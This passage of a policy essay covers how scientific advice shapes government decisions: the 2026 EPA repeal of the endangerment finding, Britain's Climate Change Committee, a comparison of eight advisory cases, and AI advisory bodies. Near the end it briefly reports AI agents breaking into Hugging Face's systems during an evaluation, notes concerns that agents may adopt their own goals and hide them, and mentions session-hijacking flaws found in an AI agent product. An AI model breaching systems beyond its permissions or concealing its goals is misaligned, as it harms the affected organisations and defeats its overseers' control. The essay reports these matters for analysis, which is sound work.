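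There is a good argument for asking qualified critics to attack a consensus, and Koonin had been recommending a formal exercise of this kind since 2017. But somebody needs to answer the critics before officials use their work. Wright's group worked in secret, included nobody who would defend the mainstream view, and published its report on the day the EPA relied on it.

Within weeks, more than 85 other scientists, organised by the climate scientists Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, submitted a rebuttal of over 400 pages. They accused the report of selective quotation and basic errors. Santer, whose IPCC chapter had caused the 1996 dispute, said the report cited his research on the cooling of the upper atmosphere but contradicted his findings.

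In August 2025 the National Academies, which include the National Academy of Sciences, began their own review without a government request and paid for it themselves. In September, before the EPA's deadline for comments, they reported that the 2009 finding had been accurate, that the evidence had since grown stronger, and that the evidence of harm was beyond scientific dispute. The Academy had advised patience in 1983, in answer to a question from Congress, but the 2025 report made it difficult for the EPA to claim that the science was still unsettled.

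### An unlawful committee

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued Wright and the group before he disbanded it in September 2025. They argued that the group was an advisory committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, and that the government had ignored the Act's requirements for openness and balance. The Act doesn't apply to groups that meet only to exchange facts or information. On 30 January 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts ruled that the group had gone further by giving the department substantive policy advice, and that the government had broken the law.

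The ruling had little practical effect. The group no longer existed, and its report stayed on government websites. The Fund had asked the EPA a week earlier to withdraw its proposal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Green Group Moves to Quash Upcoming Endangerment Rule* (2026), but the EPA went ahead with it.

### Repeal without the science

On 12 February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding and all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. At the White House that day, Trump called climate change "a giant scam" and said the finding had no basis in fact. But *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that the agency had deleted the sections of the rule that disputed the science. In the final text, the EPA says that Zeldin still has concerns about the 2009 analysis, but the repeal does not rely on them.

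The EPA gave three main reasons:

- The Clean Air Act covers only pollution that harms people through direct exposure. On this view, it lets the agency regulate soot because people breathe it in, but not carbon dioxide because it warms the planet.
- Congress never clearly gave the agency power over an issue of such economic and political importance. The EPA cited *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court rejected Obama's plan for power plants on similar grounds, and a 2024 ruling that courts need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.
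- American vehicles contribute so little to global warming that regulating them is futile.

The agency also says the repeal will save more than $1.3 trillion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Health, environmental groups sue EPA over Trump administration change to climate rules* (2026).

The first reason conflicts with *Massachusetts v. EPA* and with the Act's definition of harm to public welfare, which mentions effects on climate. An Energy Department appointee had sent the Climate Working Group that definition. The second reason is more serious, because Congress wrote the relevant parts of the Act in the 1970s without a programme of this size in mind, and none of the five justices who formed the majority in 2007 is still on the Court.

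Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) point out in *Eliminating the Foundation* that the futility argument still depends on science. American cars and trucks emit about 1.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the IPCC estimates that every trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. By a rough calculation, emissions at this rate until 2100 would add about 0.05°C. Nobody would notice so small a change, and no single rule would prevent all of it. But 20 sources of this size would add a whole degree, and few sources are bigger, so if American vehicles emit too little to regulate, almost every other source does too.

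Challengers also complain that the EPA based this part of the final rule on modelling that the public had no chance to examine. In the proposal, the agency used the Climate Working Group's report to argue that regulation would be futile. For the final rule, it replaced the report with a new analysis that reached the same conclusion.

### What the scientists achieved

The EPA dropped its scientific case for the repeal, and the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission* suggests that it did so because experts' objections to the Climate Working Group and the court's ruling had made that case too easy to attack. This is plausible, although the program opposes the repeal and is inferring the motive. The ruling came only 13 days before the final rule, so the objections that scientists had filed the previous September probably mattered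 more. The administration's own lawyers may also have played a part, since the email of 21 April shows that people close to the process had considered a purely legal repeal from the start.

The scientists had almost no effect on the decision. The EPA was working on the repeal before the Climate Working Group wrote anything, and completed it after abandoning the group's conclusions. The case resembles Safeguard, where the administration's witnesses also failed to answer the technical objections and the government built the system anyway. The scientists did change the government's stated reasons, which may have helped make the repeal harder to reverse. A later administration could easily have reversed a repeal based on weak science by citing better science. But if the Supreme Court accepts the legal argument, the EPA will be unable to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, however strong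 the evidence of danger, unless Congress changes the law.

The administration seems to want such a ruling. Jeff Holmstead (2026), a lawyer at Bracewell, thinks an early victory in the appeals court might be the worst outcome for the administration, because officials have made clear they want the case to reach the Supreme Court.

The challenges are before the federal appeals court in Washington. Seventeen health and environmental groups filed the first on 18 February, and a coalition of 24 states and many local governments followed in March. West Virginia, Kentucky and 23 other states asked to join on the EPA's side. Several challengers then asked the court to delay the case so that the EPA could reconsider its modelling, while a group of young people asked it to suspend the repeal immediately. On 5 October the court refused both requests and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for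 their written arguments, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). As of early December the repeal remained in force, and no court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

### Britain's Climate Change Committee

Britain also wrote climate advice into law, but it assigned the advising to a permanent body and made Parliament vote on the result. The Climate Change Act of 2008 began as a draft by two campaigners at Friends of the Earth. The Labour government resisted it until David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, took up the idea, according to Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025). Only five Conservative MPs voted against the Act.

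The Act commits the government to a target for 2050, originally an 80 per cent cut in emissions from their 1990 level and since 2019 net zero. It also requires carbon budgets, which are legal limits on the country's total emissions over five years. The process works like this:

1. The Climate Change Committee, an independent group of experts with its own staff, recommends a level for the next carbon budget. It has to consider costs, technology and fuel poverty as well as climate science.
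2. The government proposes a level about 12 years before the budget period starts. It can depart from the committee's advice but must publish its reasons.
3. Both houses of Parliament vote on the proposal.
4. The government must produce policies capable of meeting the budget. It chooses them itself.
5. The committee reports to Parliament every year on progress and recommends further action. The government must reply but doesn't have to agree.

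Cameron had wanted the committee to set the targets itself. Labour refused, so the committee can only advise. Its advantage over most earlier advisers is that ministers can't suppress its reports or refuse to respond to them.

Governments have accepted the committee's targets far more readily than its recommendations for meeting them. In *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026) classified the government's written replies to 592 recommendations in the annual reports from 2009 to 2020. The table shows their results, as broken down in CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), alongside the committee's record on targets.

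| Advice | Government's response |
|---|---|
| Levels of the seven carbon budgets | Adopted every time |
| Net zero by 2050, recommended in May 2019 | Made law the next month |
| 484 recommendations on cutting emissions | 22% accepted, 31% non-committal reply, 47% rejected |
| 108 recommendations on adapting to climate change | 27% accepted, 24% non-committal reply, 49% rejected |

The government accepted hardly any of these recommendations in full. It was less likely to accept advice on cutting emissions if the advice contained numbers or deadlines. It was over four times as likely to accept advice that covered several sectors as advice aimed at one. Ministers seem to prefer recommendations that don't commit anyone in particular. A carbon budget is also easier to accept than a new rule on heating or farming, because most of the burden of meeting it will fall on the government in office 12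 years later.

Written replies are an imperfect measure of influence, because a government can accept a recommendation and do nothing, or reject it and quietly adopt it later. Dudley and colleagues found that the government was nearly five times as likely to accept advice on adaptation if the committee had made the same recommendation before. Repetition may have persuaded the government, or the committee may have repeated the advice it thought the government might accept.

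Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021), in *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, collected every mention of Britain's Climate Change Committee in Parliament from 2008 to 2018. All the major parties used its analysis, mostly to hold the government to account or to argue for more ambitious policy. The study found little sign that ministers used it merely to justify decisions they had already made. This is good evidence that the committee changed what politicians argued about, but a mention in a debate doesn't show that anybody changed their vote. The study also ends just before the parties began to disagree about the emissions target itself.

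The best evidence of an effect on policy concerns electricity. Michael Grubb, a former member of the committee, told MPs that carbon budgets had been a major driver of the electricity market reform of 2013 (House of Commons' *Committee oral evidence* (2025)). Grubb had helped to design the system he was praising, but the reform did guarantee prices for new wind farms, and Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024. Cheaper renewables and a carbon tax also helped to end coal power. Britain met its first three carbon budgets, partly because of the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

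The courts have enforced the duty to have an adequate plan. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's plan was unlawful because it did not explain in enough detail how it would meet the sixth carbon budget. The policies that officials had quantified added up to only about 95 per cent of the required cuts, and nobody had told the minister who approved the plan. The court rejected the revised plan in May 2024, and the government published a third in October 2025. The committee still found large gaps in its 2026 progress report. Britain has promised to cut emissions by 68 per cent between 1990 and 2030, but the Institution of Civil Engineers notes that only 58 per cent of the necessary reductions have credible or low-risk plans and 17 per cent have no plan.

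### The proposals to repeal the Act

On 2 October 2025 the Conservatives, now in opposition, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. The party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) argues that the act forces ministers to adopt policies that raise energy bills and drive industry out of Britain, while emissions elsewhere keep rising. The party says it would put cheap energy first so that people can afford electric products. Reform UK, a populist party to its right, also wants to drop the net-zero target.

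Carbon Brief correctly replies that the Act does not specify which policies ministers must adopt. But the Conservatives are right that it limits ministers' choices, since the High Court rejected two Conservative government plans for failing to show enough emissions cuts. The Conservatives' point about other countries is the EPA's futility argument applied to a whole country. Britain produces about 1 per cent of global emissions, but countries that each produce no more than that together produce about a third, according to Carbon Brief.

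The old consensus has gone. In 2021 MPs considered the sixth carbon budget in a small committee, without a full debate in the House of Commons. The government proposed the seventh in June 2026, following the Climate Change Committee's advice to cut emissions by 87 per cent from 1990 levels by around 2040. On 23 June the House of Lords voted by 61 to 60 to regret the budget, citing energy prices and deindustrialisation, but the vote had no legal effect (UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026)). The House of Commons approved the budget the next day by more than three to one, though over 90 MPs voted against it.

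Opponents of the Climate Change Act have already introduced a private member's bill to repeal it, the *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026), but it has little chance without government support. A future government with a majority could pass its own. The barrister Estelle Dehon told Carbon Brief that repealing the Act without a similar replacement would break Britain's treaty obligations, but Parliament can legally pass a law that does so. Repeal would still be more difficult than in the United States, where the EPA withdrew the endangerment finding without asking Congress. A British government would have to get its bill through both houses, and the Climate Change Committee could still advise them on it.

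## Explanations of when advice prevails, tested against the cases

Each of the eight cases contains several decisions, and the advisers usually did better on some than on others, so the table is a rough summary. "Implementation" means how officials carried out a decision.

| Case | Main channels | Did the experts agree? | Who else wanted the same result? | What the advice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
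| Atomic weapons, 1945–1954 | Official panels, petitions, Congress, the press | No, except the official committee that opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb | On civilian control, some senators and the president's budget office | Question, reasons, some implementation, probably the decision on civilian control |
| Test ban, 1957–1963 | Presidential committee, talks with Soviet scientists | No | A public worried about fallout, and probably Eisenhower himself | Question, reasons, probably the 1958 suspension, implementation slowly |
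| Missile defence since 1967 | Presidential committee, Senate testimony, published studies | Mostly | McNamara on the large system, suburban residents | Question, reasons, part of the 1972 treaty, some implementation |
| End of US nuclear testing since 1992 | JASON, the weapons laboratories | Mostly, once the laboratories had promises of support | Clinton, France and other governments | Reasons, and the decision modestly |
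| Encryption, 1975–2000 | Published papers and flaws | Mostly, outside government | Nobody powerful in 1976, the computer industry in the 1990s | Question, implementation, part of the decision to drop key escrow |
| Encryption since 2007 | Published flaws, open letters | Mostly, outside government | Technology companies, privacy groups, some governments | Reasons, the question to some extent, few decisions |
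| IPCC since 1988 | Assessments that governments approve | Yes, on the physical science | The European Union, small island states | Question, reasons, some targets, how governments count emissions |
| National climate policy since 1965 | Academy reports, legal findings, a statutory committee | Yes, with few exceptions | Several US states, and until recently all the main British parties | Question, reasons, British targets, the US finding of 2009 |

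Advisers affected the question being considered in seven of the eight cases, and the stated reasons for the decision also in seven. They clearly or probably affected far fewer of the decisions themselves, and other influences usually contributed too. Most explanations of when advice prevails are about decisions, so this section tests them mainly against decisions.

### Access to the leader

The test suspension of 1958 is the best evidence that access matters. For years Eisenhower had heard mainly from opponents of a test ban, and he suspended testing within a year of bringing other scientists into the White House. But access was not enough in 1967. Johnson met every presidential science adviser since Sputnik that January, and in September his administration announced a missile defence that most of them thought unnecessary. The campaigners of 1945 and the cryptographers of the 1990s got much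 of what they wanted without comparable access.

Access is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for advice to prevail. It seems to help most when a leader already leans towards the advice and someone else controls the technical information. Burja and Lerangis argue that the atomic scientists failed because they did not hold power, but that claim needs the same qualification.

### Agreement among experts

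Haas observed that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, governments tend to settle technical issues on political grounds. The 1959 dispute over earthquake counts fits this well, because each side's doubts gave its government a reason to wait.

Agreement among scientists does not ensure that their advice prevails, though. Truman overruled a unanimous committee on the hydrogen bomb, and the Senate let Safeguard proceed although nearly all the independent experts opposed it. In 1946 the profession won despite being divided, with its most famous scientists on the losing side. Agreement is also hard to measure fairly, because officials who want a disagreement can usually arrange one, as Wright did with only five people, who produced a rival review of climate science.

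### A powerful ally

Allies explain more of the decisions than access or agreement does. The two encryption disputes of the last century are the best comparison. Diffie and Hellman lost the first without the computer industry's support and won the second with it, though the market for encryption had also grown a great deal by then. Clinton's test ban needed the support of the weapons laboratories, and the 1963 treaty needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The 1946 law is again the hardest case to explain, because the scientists prevailed even though the Army opposed them and their allies in government were fairly weak.

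But when an ally already makes victory likely, expert advice can add less to the chance of winning. If, for example, the companies alone would have had an 85 per cent chance of defeating escrow and the cryptographers raised it to 95, the experts would nearly always be on the winning side, but their advice would add only ten points. If the companies had been divided and the chance without advice had been 40 per cent, the same experts might have raised it to 65. They would have lost more often, but their advice would have added 25 points. A strong ally therefore predicts whether experts get what they want much better than it predicts how much their advice changes the outcome.

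Advice can also create the ally, as it did when new measurements of the ozone layer turned DuPont against CFCs in 1988.

### A claim that others can check

Checkable claims usually win the technical argument, but they don't always change policy. Blaze's attack on the Clipper chip worked for anyone who tried it, and nobody could deny that a machine had broken DES in 1998. Anyone could also have checked Diffie and Hellman's arithmetic in 1976, but the government issued the short key anyway. The public demonstration that Dual EC could contain a back door had little effect for six years. The arithmetic of false alarms is simple, yet most EU governments voted to make voluntary scanning permanent.

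Officials have also accepted advice that outsiders could not check. The judgement that American warheads would stay reliable without tests depended on secret data, and Clinton relied on assurances from the laboratory directors. Checkability limits the reasons officials can give more than it limits their choice of policy. If an outsider shows that a technical claim is false, officials may have to drop it, but they can often keep the policy by finding another justification.

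### Timing

In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of technology, described what is now called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, society can still control it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control is "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling review the dilemma in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

The 1965 report on carbon dioxide shows the first difficulty, since it could not specify how much warming to expect. The Franck Report shows the second, because it arrived when the government had nearly finished building the bomb and had already planned how to use it. But the dilemma isn't inevitable. Diffie and Hellman could calculate the weakness of DES before the government issued it, when a longer key would have delayed the standard by a year or two at most.

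Late advice sometimes works too, although commitment makes it harder for governments to change course. Congress cancelled the supersonic airliner after years of spending, and the government gave up on escrow after it had built the chip and adopted the standard.

Collingridge's remedy was to keep options open, for instance by building many small installations rather than a few huge ones. Clinton's 1995 decision to seek a complete test ban followed similar logic, since he relied on a right to withdraw from the treaty if a serious fault appeared in the weapons.

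### A legal duty to respond

The effect of a legal duty depends on what it requires. The Clean Air Act required regulation once the EPA found that a pollutant was dangerous, which gave the science unusual influence in 2009. British law requires Parliament to vote on carbon budgets, and governments have adopted the level recommended by the Climate Change Committee every time. Ministers only have to reply to the committee's other recommendations, and they mostly decline them. Oppenheimer's committee had a legal right to give advice, but Truman had no duty to act on it.

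This explanation accounts for the decisions well, but it partly shifts the question to why a legislature created the duty in the first place. A later government can also repeal the law or reinterpret it. The EPA reinterpreted it in 2026, and the scientific evidence could not prevent the change.

### Independence of funding and appointment

Advisers' independence is a poor predictor of whether their advice prevails. PSAC depended entirely on the president, yet it had more influence in 1958 than most independent groups ever have. The scientists who write to the EU about scanning don't depend on its governments for their appointments, but they have changed few decisions. The Climate Working Group shows that officials may choose advisers because they already know what the advisers think.

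Independence lets scientists keep giving advice that officials don't want. Nixon could abolish PSAC, but JASON could continue after the Pentagon cancelled its contract because it had another customer. The National Academies could review the endangerment finding in 2025 without a government request because they had their own money. Officials could not stop either body from giving advice, though neither could make the government listen.

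### What the theories predict

The theory of epistemic communities starts from leaders' uncertainty. Haas argued that leaders often seek expert help only after a crisis or shock, because they can no longer tell who their allies are or which strategy will keep them in power, and because their usual procedures may have stopped working. On this theory, advice should matter most when leaders don't yet know what they want. Haas also identified a limit, citing a study of the postwar economic settlement in the same 1992 collection. Experts in that case could agree only on matters away from the main political disputes.

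The theory fits 1946, when hardly anyone knew what atomic energy would mean and the United States offered to put it under international control. It also explains why governments still resist climate science even though the science has become stronger. They now know very well who would have to pay, so they have less need of experts to tell them where their interests lie. The decision to build the hydrogen bomb is a problem for the theory. The Soviet test was a severe shock, but Truman responded by following the simplest available rule, which was to build whatever the Russians could build.

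Adler (1992) added an evolutionary account. Experts produce competing ideas, politicians select some of them, and institutions then preserve these and spread them to other countries. This describes the path from American arms control theory to the 1972 treaty quite accurately. It also explains why a loose coalition of factions could succeed, since politicians needed a usable idea more than a united profession. The account's weakness is that politicians' choices are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

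Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, are more concerned with how people produce advice. They argue that it needs three qualities:

- **Credibility.** The audience believes that the information is technically sound.
- **Salience, or relevance.** It bears on a choice the audience actually faces, and arrives in time.
- **Legitimacy.** The audience thinks the process was fair and considered its concerns.

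Advice that is too weak on any one of these qualities will probably fail, even if it is strong on the others. A global assessment of biodiversity, for example, had little influence because the governments it was meant for were not interested in its questions. The qualities can also conflict. Scientists who work closely with officials learn what the officials need to know but may look less independent.

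The IPCC is an extreme case of this trade-off. Approving every line gave governments a strong sense of ownership, but it also made the text on mitigation blander. The theory also explains why the Climate Working Group's report became a liability. The report was highly relevant to the EPA's decision, but the group's secrecy and one-sided membership damaged its credibility and legitimacy, and the agency dropped the report.

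Cash and colleagues based their argument on water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries, where users often want the information. Their argument is harder to apply when users don't want it. The National Academies' 2025 review was timely and technically strong, but it did not stop the repeal. A defender could answer that the administration did not consider the Academies legitimate, but if the only evidence is that the administration ignored them, the theory can explain any failure after the event. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure salience, credibility and legitimacy before the decision. The later article *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) makes a more modest claim, that science is "more likely to be effective" when it has these qualities, which fits the cases better.

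### Science as justification

Sceptics argue that politicians mostly use science to support choices they have already made. *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell 2008) made this view testable by distinguishing three uses of expertise and listing the signs of each. The examples here come from the eight cases.

| Use | Signs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental: to do the job better | Research matches the organisation's practical needs, decision-makers study it closely, and they don't care about publicity | Killian's secret study of surprise attack |
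| Legitimising: to look competent | Decision-makers take little interest in the details but publicise their use of research widely | Part of Eisenhower's reason for appointing a science adviser after Sputnik |
| Substantiating: to support a position | Research follows the lines of the dispute, and officials publicise the parts that help them | The Climate Working Group |

Boswell expects to see the substantiating use where a policy is contested and all sides accept that evidence should settle the matter. This fits most of the eight cases. Boswell illustrated the theory with the European Commission's immigration department and acknowledged choosing a case that favoured it.

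Sarewitz (2004) goes further in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, arguing that good science often gives each side real facts to support its position. The paper's example is the 2000 American presidential election. The official margin in Florida was 537 votes, and machines had rejected more than 175,000 ballots that seemed to contain no vote or too many. Statisticians, engineers and psychologists trying to find the true result would have studied different sources of error, but they would still have needed a rule for what counted as a vote. An unofficial recount later found that either candidate could have won, depending on that rule. The courts settled the matter in 36 days without establishing the true count. Sarewitz concludes that people have to settle a dispute about values politically before science can help.

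The seismologists of 1959 fit Sarewitz's argument, since both sides had technical reasons for formulas that suited their governments. The argument fits ozone less well, because new evidence quickly changed DuPont's position. The EPA also would not have needed to delete its scientific case in 2026 if officials could always find respectable science for their side.

The sceptics may also underestimate the influence that experts appointed for show can gain. Haas noted that experts whom leaders consult for political reasons sometimes impose their own views. Eisenhower created PSAC partly to reassure the public, and five months later it recommended a halt to nuclear testing, which nobody had asked it to consider.

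### Evidence from legislatures

Two large American studies give some idea of how legislators use research in ordinary lawmaking, to which famous disputes are a poor guide. *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial that divided 96 congressional offices into two groups. Staff in one group described their work on child and family policy and then met researchers with relevant expertise, whom the trial's programme had trained to work with Congress. The other offices received publicly available material based on research.

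Over the next six months the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which contained research language, such as a reference to a study or a call for one. The share of offices that introduced a bill with research language was about 23 per cent higher in the programme than in the control group. The programme did not change how likely an office was to introduce any bill on children and families. Staff in the programme also rated research about 7 per cent more valuable for understanding issues, but no more valuable for directly shaping a policy or defending one.

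Because the offices that took part were chosen at random, the trial is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the eight cases. It supports a modest version of the access explanation, in which regular contact changes how staff think about a problem. But the outcome measured was the wording of bills, most of which never become law, and a bill that cites a study may not follow it. The researchers also began by asking the offices what they wanted, so the trial provides little evidence about advice that officials don't want, which is what most of the eight cases were about.

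Furnas, LaPira and Wang examined citations on a much larger scale in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025). They traced the scientific papers cited in 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and in 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideology. The share of documents citing any science rose from under 20 per cent in 1995 to over 35 per cent in 2020. Documents from committees under Democratic control were about 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. Documents from think tanks on the left were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from think tanks on the right.

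The two sides also cited different papers. Only 5 to 6 per cent of the papers appeared in documents from both, compared with the 12 to 13 per cent expected if party made no difference. Many papers were cited only once, so both sides could not have cited them. Among papers that committees cited at least twice, both sides cited 31 per cent, against an expected 59 per cent. This was not just because the parties care about different subjects. Two think tanks that wrote about the minimum wage cited 62 papers between them, but only one paper was cited by both. The think tank on the left mostly cited work on who gains from a higher minimum wage, and the one on the right cited work on lost jobs.

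That closely matches what Sarewitz described. The same study also surveyed about 3,500 officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and other political professionals, and found that 61 per cent of the Democrats but only 23 per cent of the Republicans called the National Academies very trustworthy. An Academy report is therefore likely to persuade Democrats much more than Republicans, even when its experts agree.

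A citation is still weak evidence of use. Committee documents include statements by witnesses, so some of the difference may reflect whom each party invites. The study left out centrist think tanks, which probably makes the gap between think tanks look larger than it is across the field. Furnas and colleagues also point out that American scientists are mostly Democrats and may study questions that interest Democrats. But papers that committees cited at least 14 times were about as likely to appear on both sides as chance would predict. *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers* describes a follow-up in which shared citations were more common in economics than on subjects such as race and gender. Furnas said there that the parties have different goals for taxation but cite some of the same economists.

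### How far eight cases can support a rule

Eight cases are too few to show which of the seven explanations is correct. If each explanation is either true or false of a case, the seven can combine in 128 ways, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them. The explanations also overlap. A leader who wants certain advice tends to grant access, appoint agreeable experts and ask early, so it's hard to tell which of these led the advice to prevail.

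The cases are also not independent of one another. Garwin appears in several of them, Diffie appears in both encryption disputes of the last century, and the advisers of the late 1950s remembered what had happened to Oppenheimer. Five of the cases are almost entirely American, and the United States is prominent in the other three. Cross complains that research on epistemic communities focuses too narrowly on scientists, and these cases have the same limitation. They provide little evidence about how lawyers, economists or military officers advise governments, or about countries where critics can't publish.

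The cases are more useful for ruling explanations out than for confirming them, because one clear exception refutes a claim that a condition is always necessary or sufficient. Experts prevailed on the 1946 law without agreeing among themselves, and they lost on the hydrogen bomb despite being unanimous and having a legal right to advise. Comparing cases that have some conditions in common is also more informative than counting across all eight. Clinton and the Senate considered much the same evidence on nuclear testing and reached opposite decisions, so the quality of the evidence is unlikely to explain the difference.

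The selection of cases probably makes advice look weaker than it is in everyday government. Historians and journalists have much more reason to write about advisers whom a president defied or a general silenced than about a panel whose sensible recommendation an agency quietly adopted.

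## AI researchers as advisers: what carries over

AI researchers now advise governments through a UN panel, an international report, government testing institutes and occasional commissions such as one in California. None of these existed before November 2023, so their record is short. The California commission is the only one whose advice clearly shaped a law.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Countries agreed to it by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The secretary-general then recommended 40 members. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

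The consensus had gone by the time the Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026. The United States demanded a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. It lost by 117 votes to 2, and only Paraguay voted with it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Two Americans sit on the panel in a personal capacity, but the panel started without the support of the government whose decisions probably matter most. By the panel's own figures, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.

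The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July, three months after it began work. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel warned that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. It could not reach a confident conclusion on several questions, including how AI will affect jobs and how much easier it makes biological attacks. The panel is not allowed to study military AI, so it cannot address the kind of question that Oppenheimer's committee and PSAC mostly advised on.

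The panel's first brief, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), examined an incident that summer in which AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. Bengio said researchers had long warned that loss of control would require a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, and that all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that someone had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

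Bengio had told a session in February that agents running for long periods with access to credentials and the internet were a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The warning evidently didn't prevent the breach. In the same week as the brief, he asked the UN Security Council for a licensing system for the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The panel itself is not allowed to recommend policies. It may have helped put loss of control on the Security Council's agenda, but it is too early to credit it with any government's decision.

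### A panel without government approval

The panel's founders knew the IPCC well and departed from it in most respects.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the panel's elected scientific leaders choose | The secretary-general recommends 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them for three years |
| Speed | Five to seven years for a full set of reports | Three months for the preliminary report, then one report a year, plus briefs |
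| Government approval | Line by line for each summary | None |
| Rules of procedure | Governments decide | The panel's own leaders decide |

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke judges this design by whether it can balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. Too much government involvement damages credibility, and too little can make the findings irrelevant to policymakers. Oweke thinks the panel has unusual freedom and impressive members, but its experts, who mostly meet online and don't know UN politics, must invent their working methods while producing a report every year. Oweke previously negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which had wanted governments to have a somewhat larger role, a position richer countries fiercely opposed.

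The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could amend the wording of reports, and approve them, by a two-thirds vote. This would have prevented a single objector from blocking a sentence, as can happen at the IPCC, but it would also have let two-thirds of the council rewrite a sentence that the scientists thought correct. The ozone assessments succeeded without line-by-line approval, so the AI panel can probably do without it too. But no government has formally accepted the AI panel's findings, so any government can ignore the report without contradicting itself.

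A panel that is independent of governments may still depend on companies. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI work mainly for large American technology firms. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the panel has published no declarations of its members' interests. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments filter the panel's text. The panel had already stated in July that it had full discretion over the content, and in September it added that the UN does not review or approve its findings. The complaint about undisclosed interests is harder to answer. In February, Britain had asked the members to agree on and publish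 rules for handling evidence and disagreements.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's definition of AI. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems that people design. The OECD dropped both references in 2023, and the EU restored the one to design in its AI Act the next year. The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning who builds them or sets their objectives. Salvaggio thinks this omission will steer policy away from developers' responsibility, and that warnings about extinction give AI companies free advertising.

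The criticism of the definition is fair, and other bodies do reuse definitions, as the EU did with much of the OECD's. The criticism is less fair to the report as a whole, which attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions and notes that private firms make many of them. The advertising argument doesn't show that the warnings are wrong, though if companies do benefit from them, that is a reason to check the evidence more carefully.

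### The other advisers

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in November 2023. An interim version appeared in May 2024. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* notes that the first full report followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in France. The second came out in February 2026. About 100 experts contribute, and people at the main AI companies have reviewed drafts. The report summarises research on what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies. Its main influence so far has been on other advisers. The UN panel cites it for several important claims, including that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill, so a government that reads both reports is not getting two independent opinions.

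Britain and the United States also employ researchers to test AI models. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Both look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, sometimes before a model's release, and have mostly relied on companies for voluntary access.

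The institutes' clearest effects have been on companies' products. In 2025 the American centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Attackers could combine them to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed both within one working day of the report. Few government advisers have got such a quick response, but OpenAI had every reason to want the flaws fixed. A company would have much less reason to follow advice to withhold a profitable model.

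Governments can also act quickly on AI. Tucker and colleagues describe a Commerce Department order of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide. Officials reversed it after 18 days. Neither the order nor its reversal went through a statutory process, whereas the EPA had to make a formal finding on the science before it could regulate greenhouse gases.

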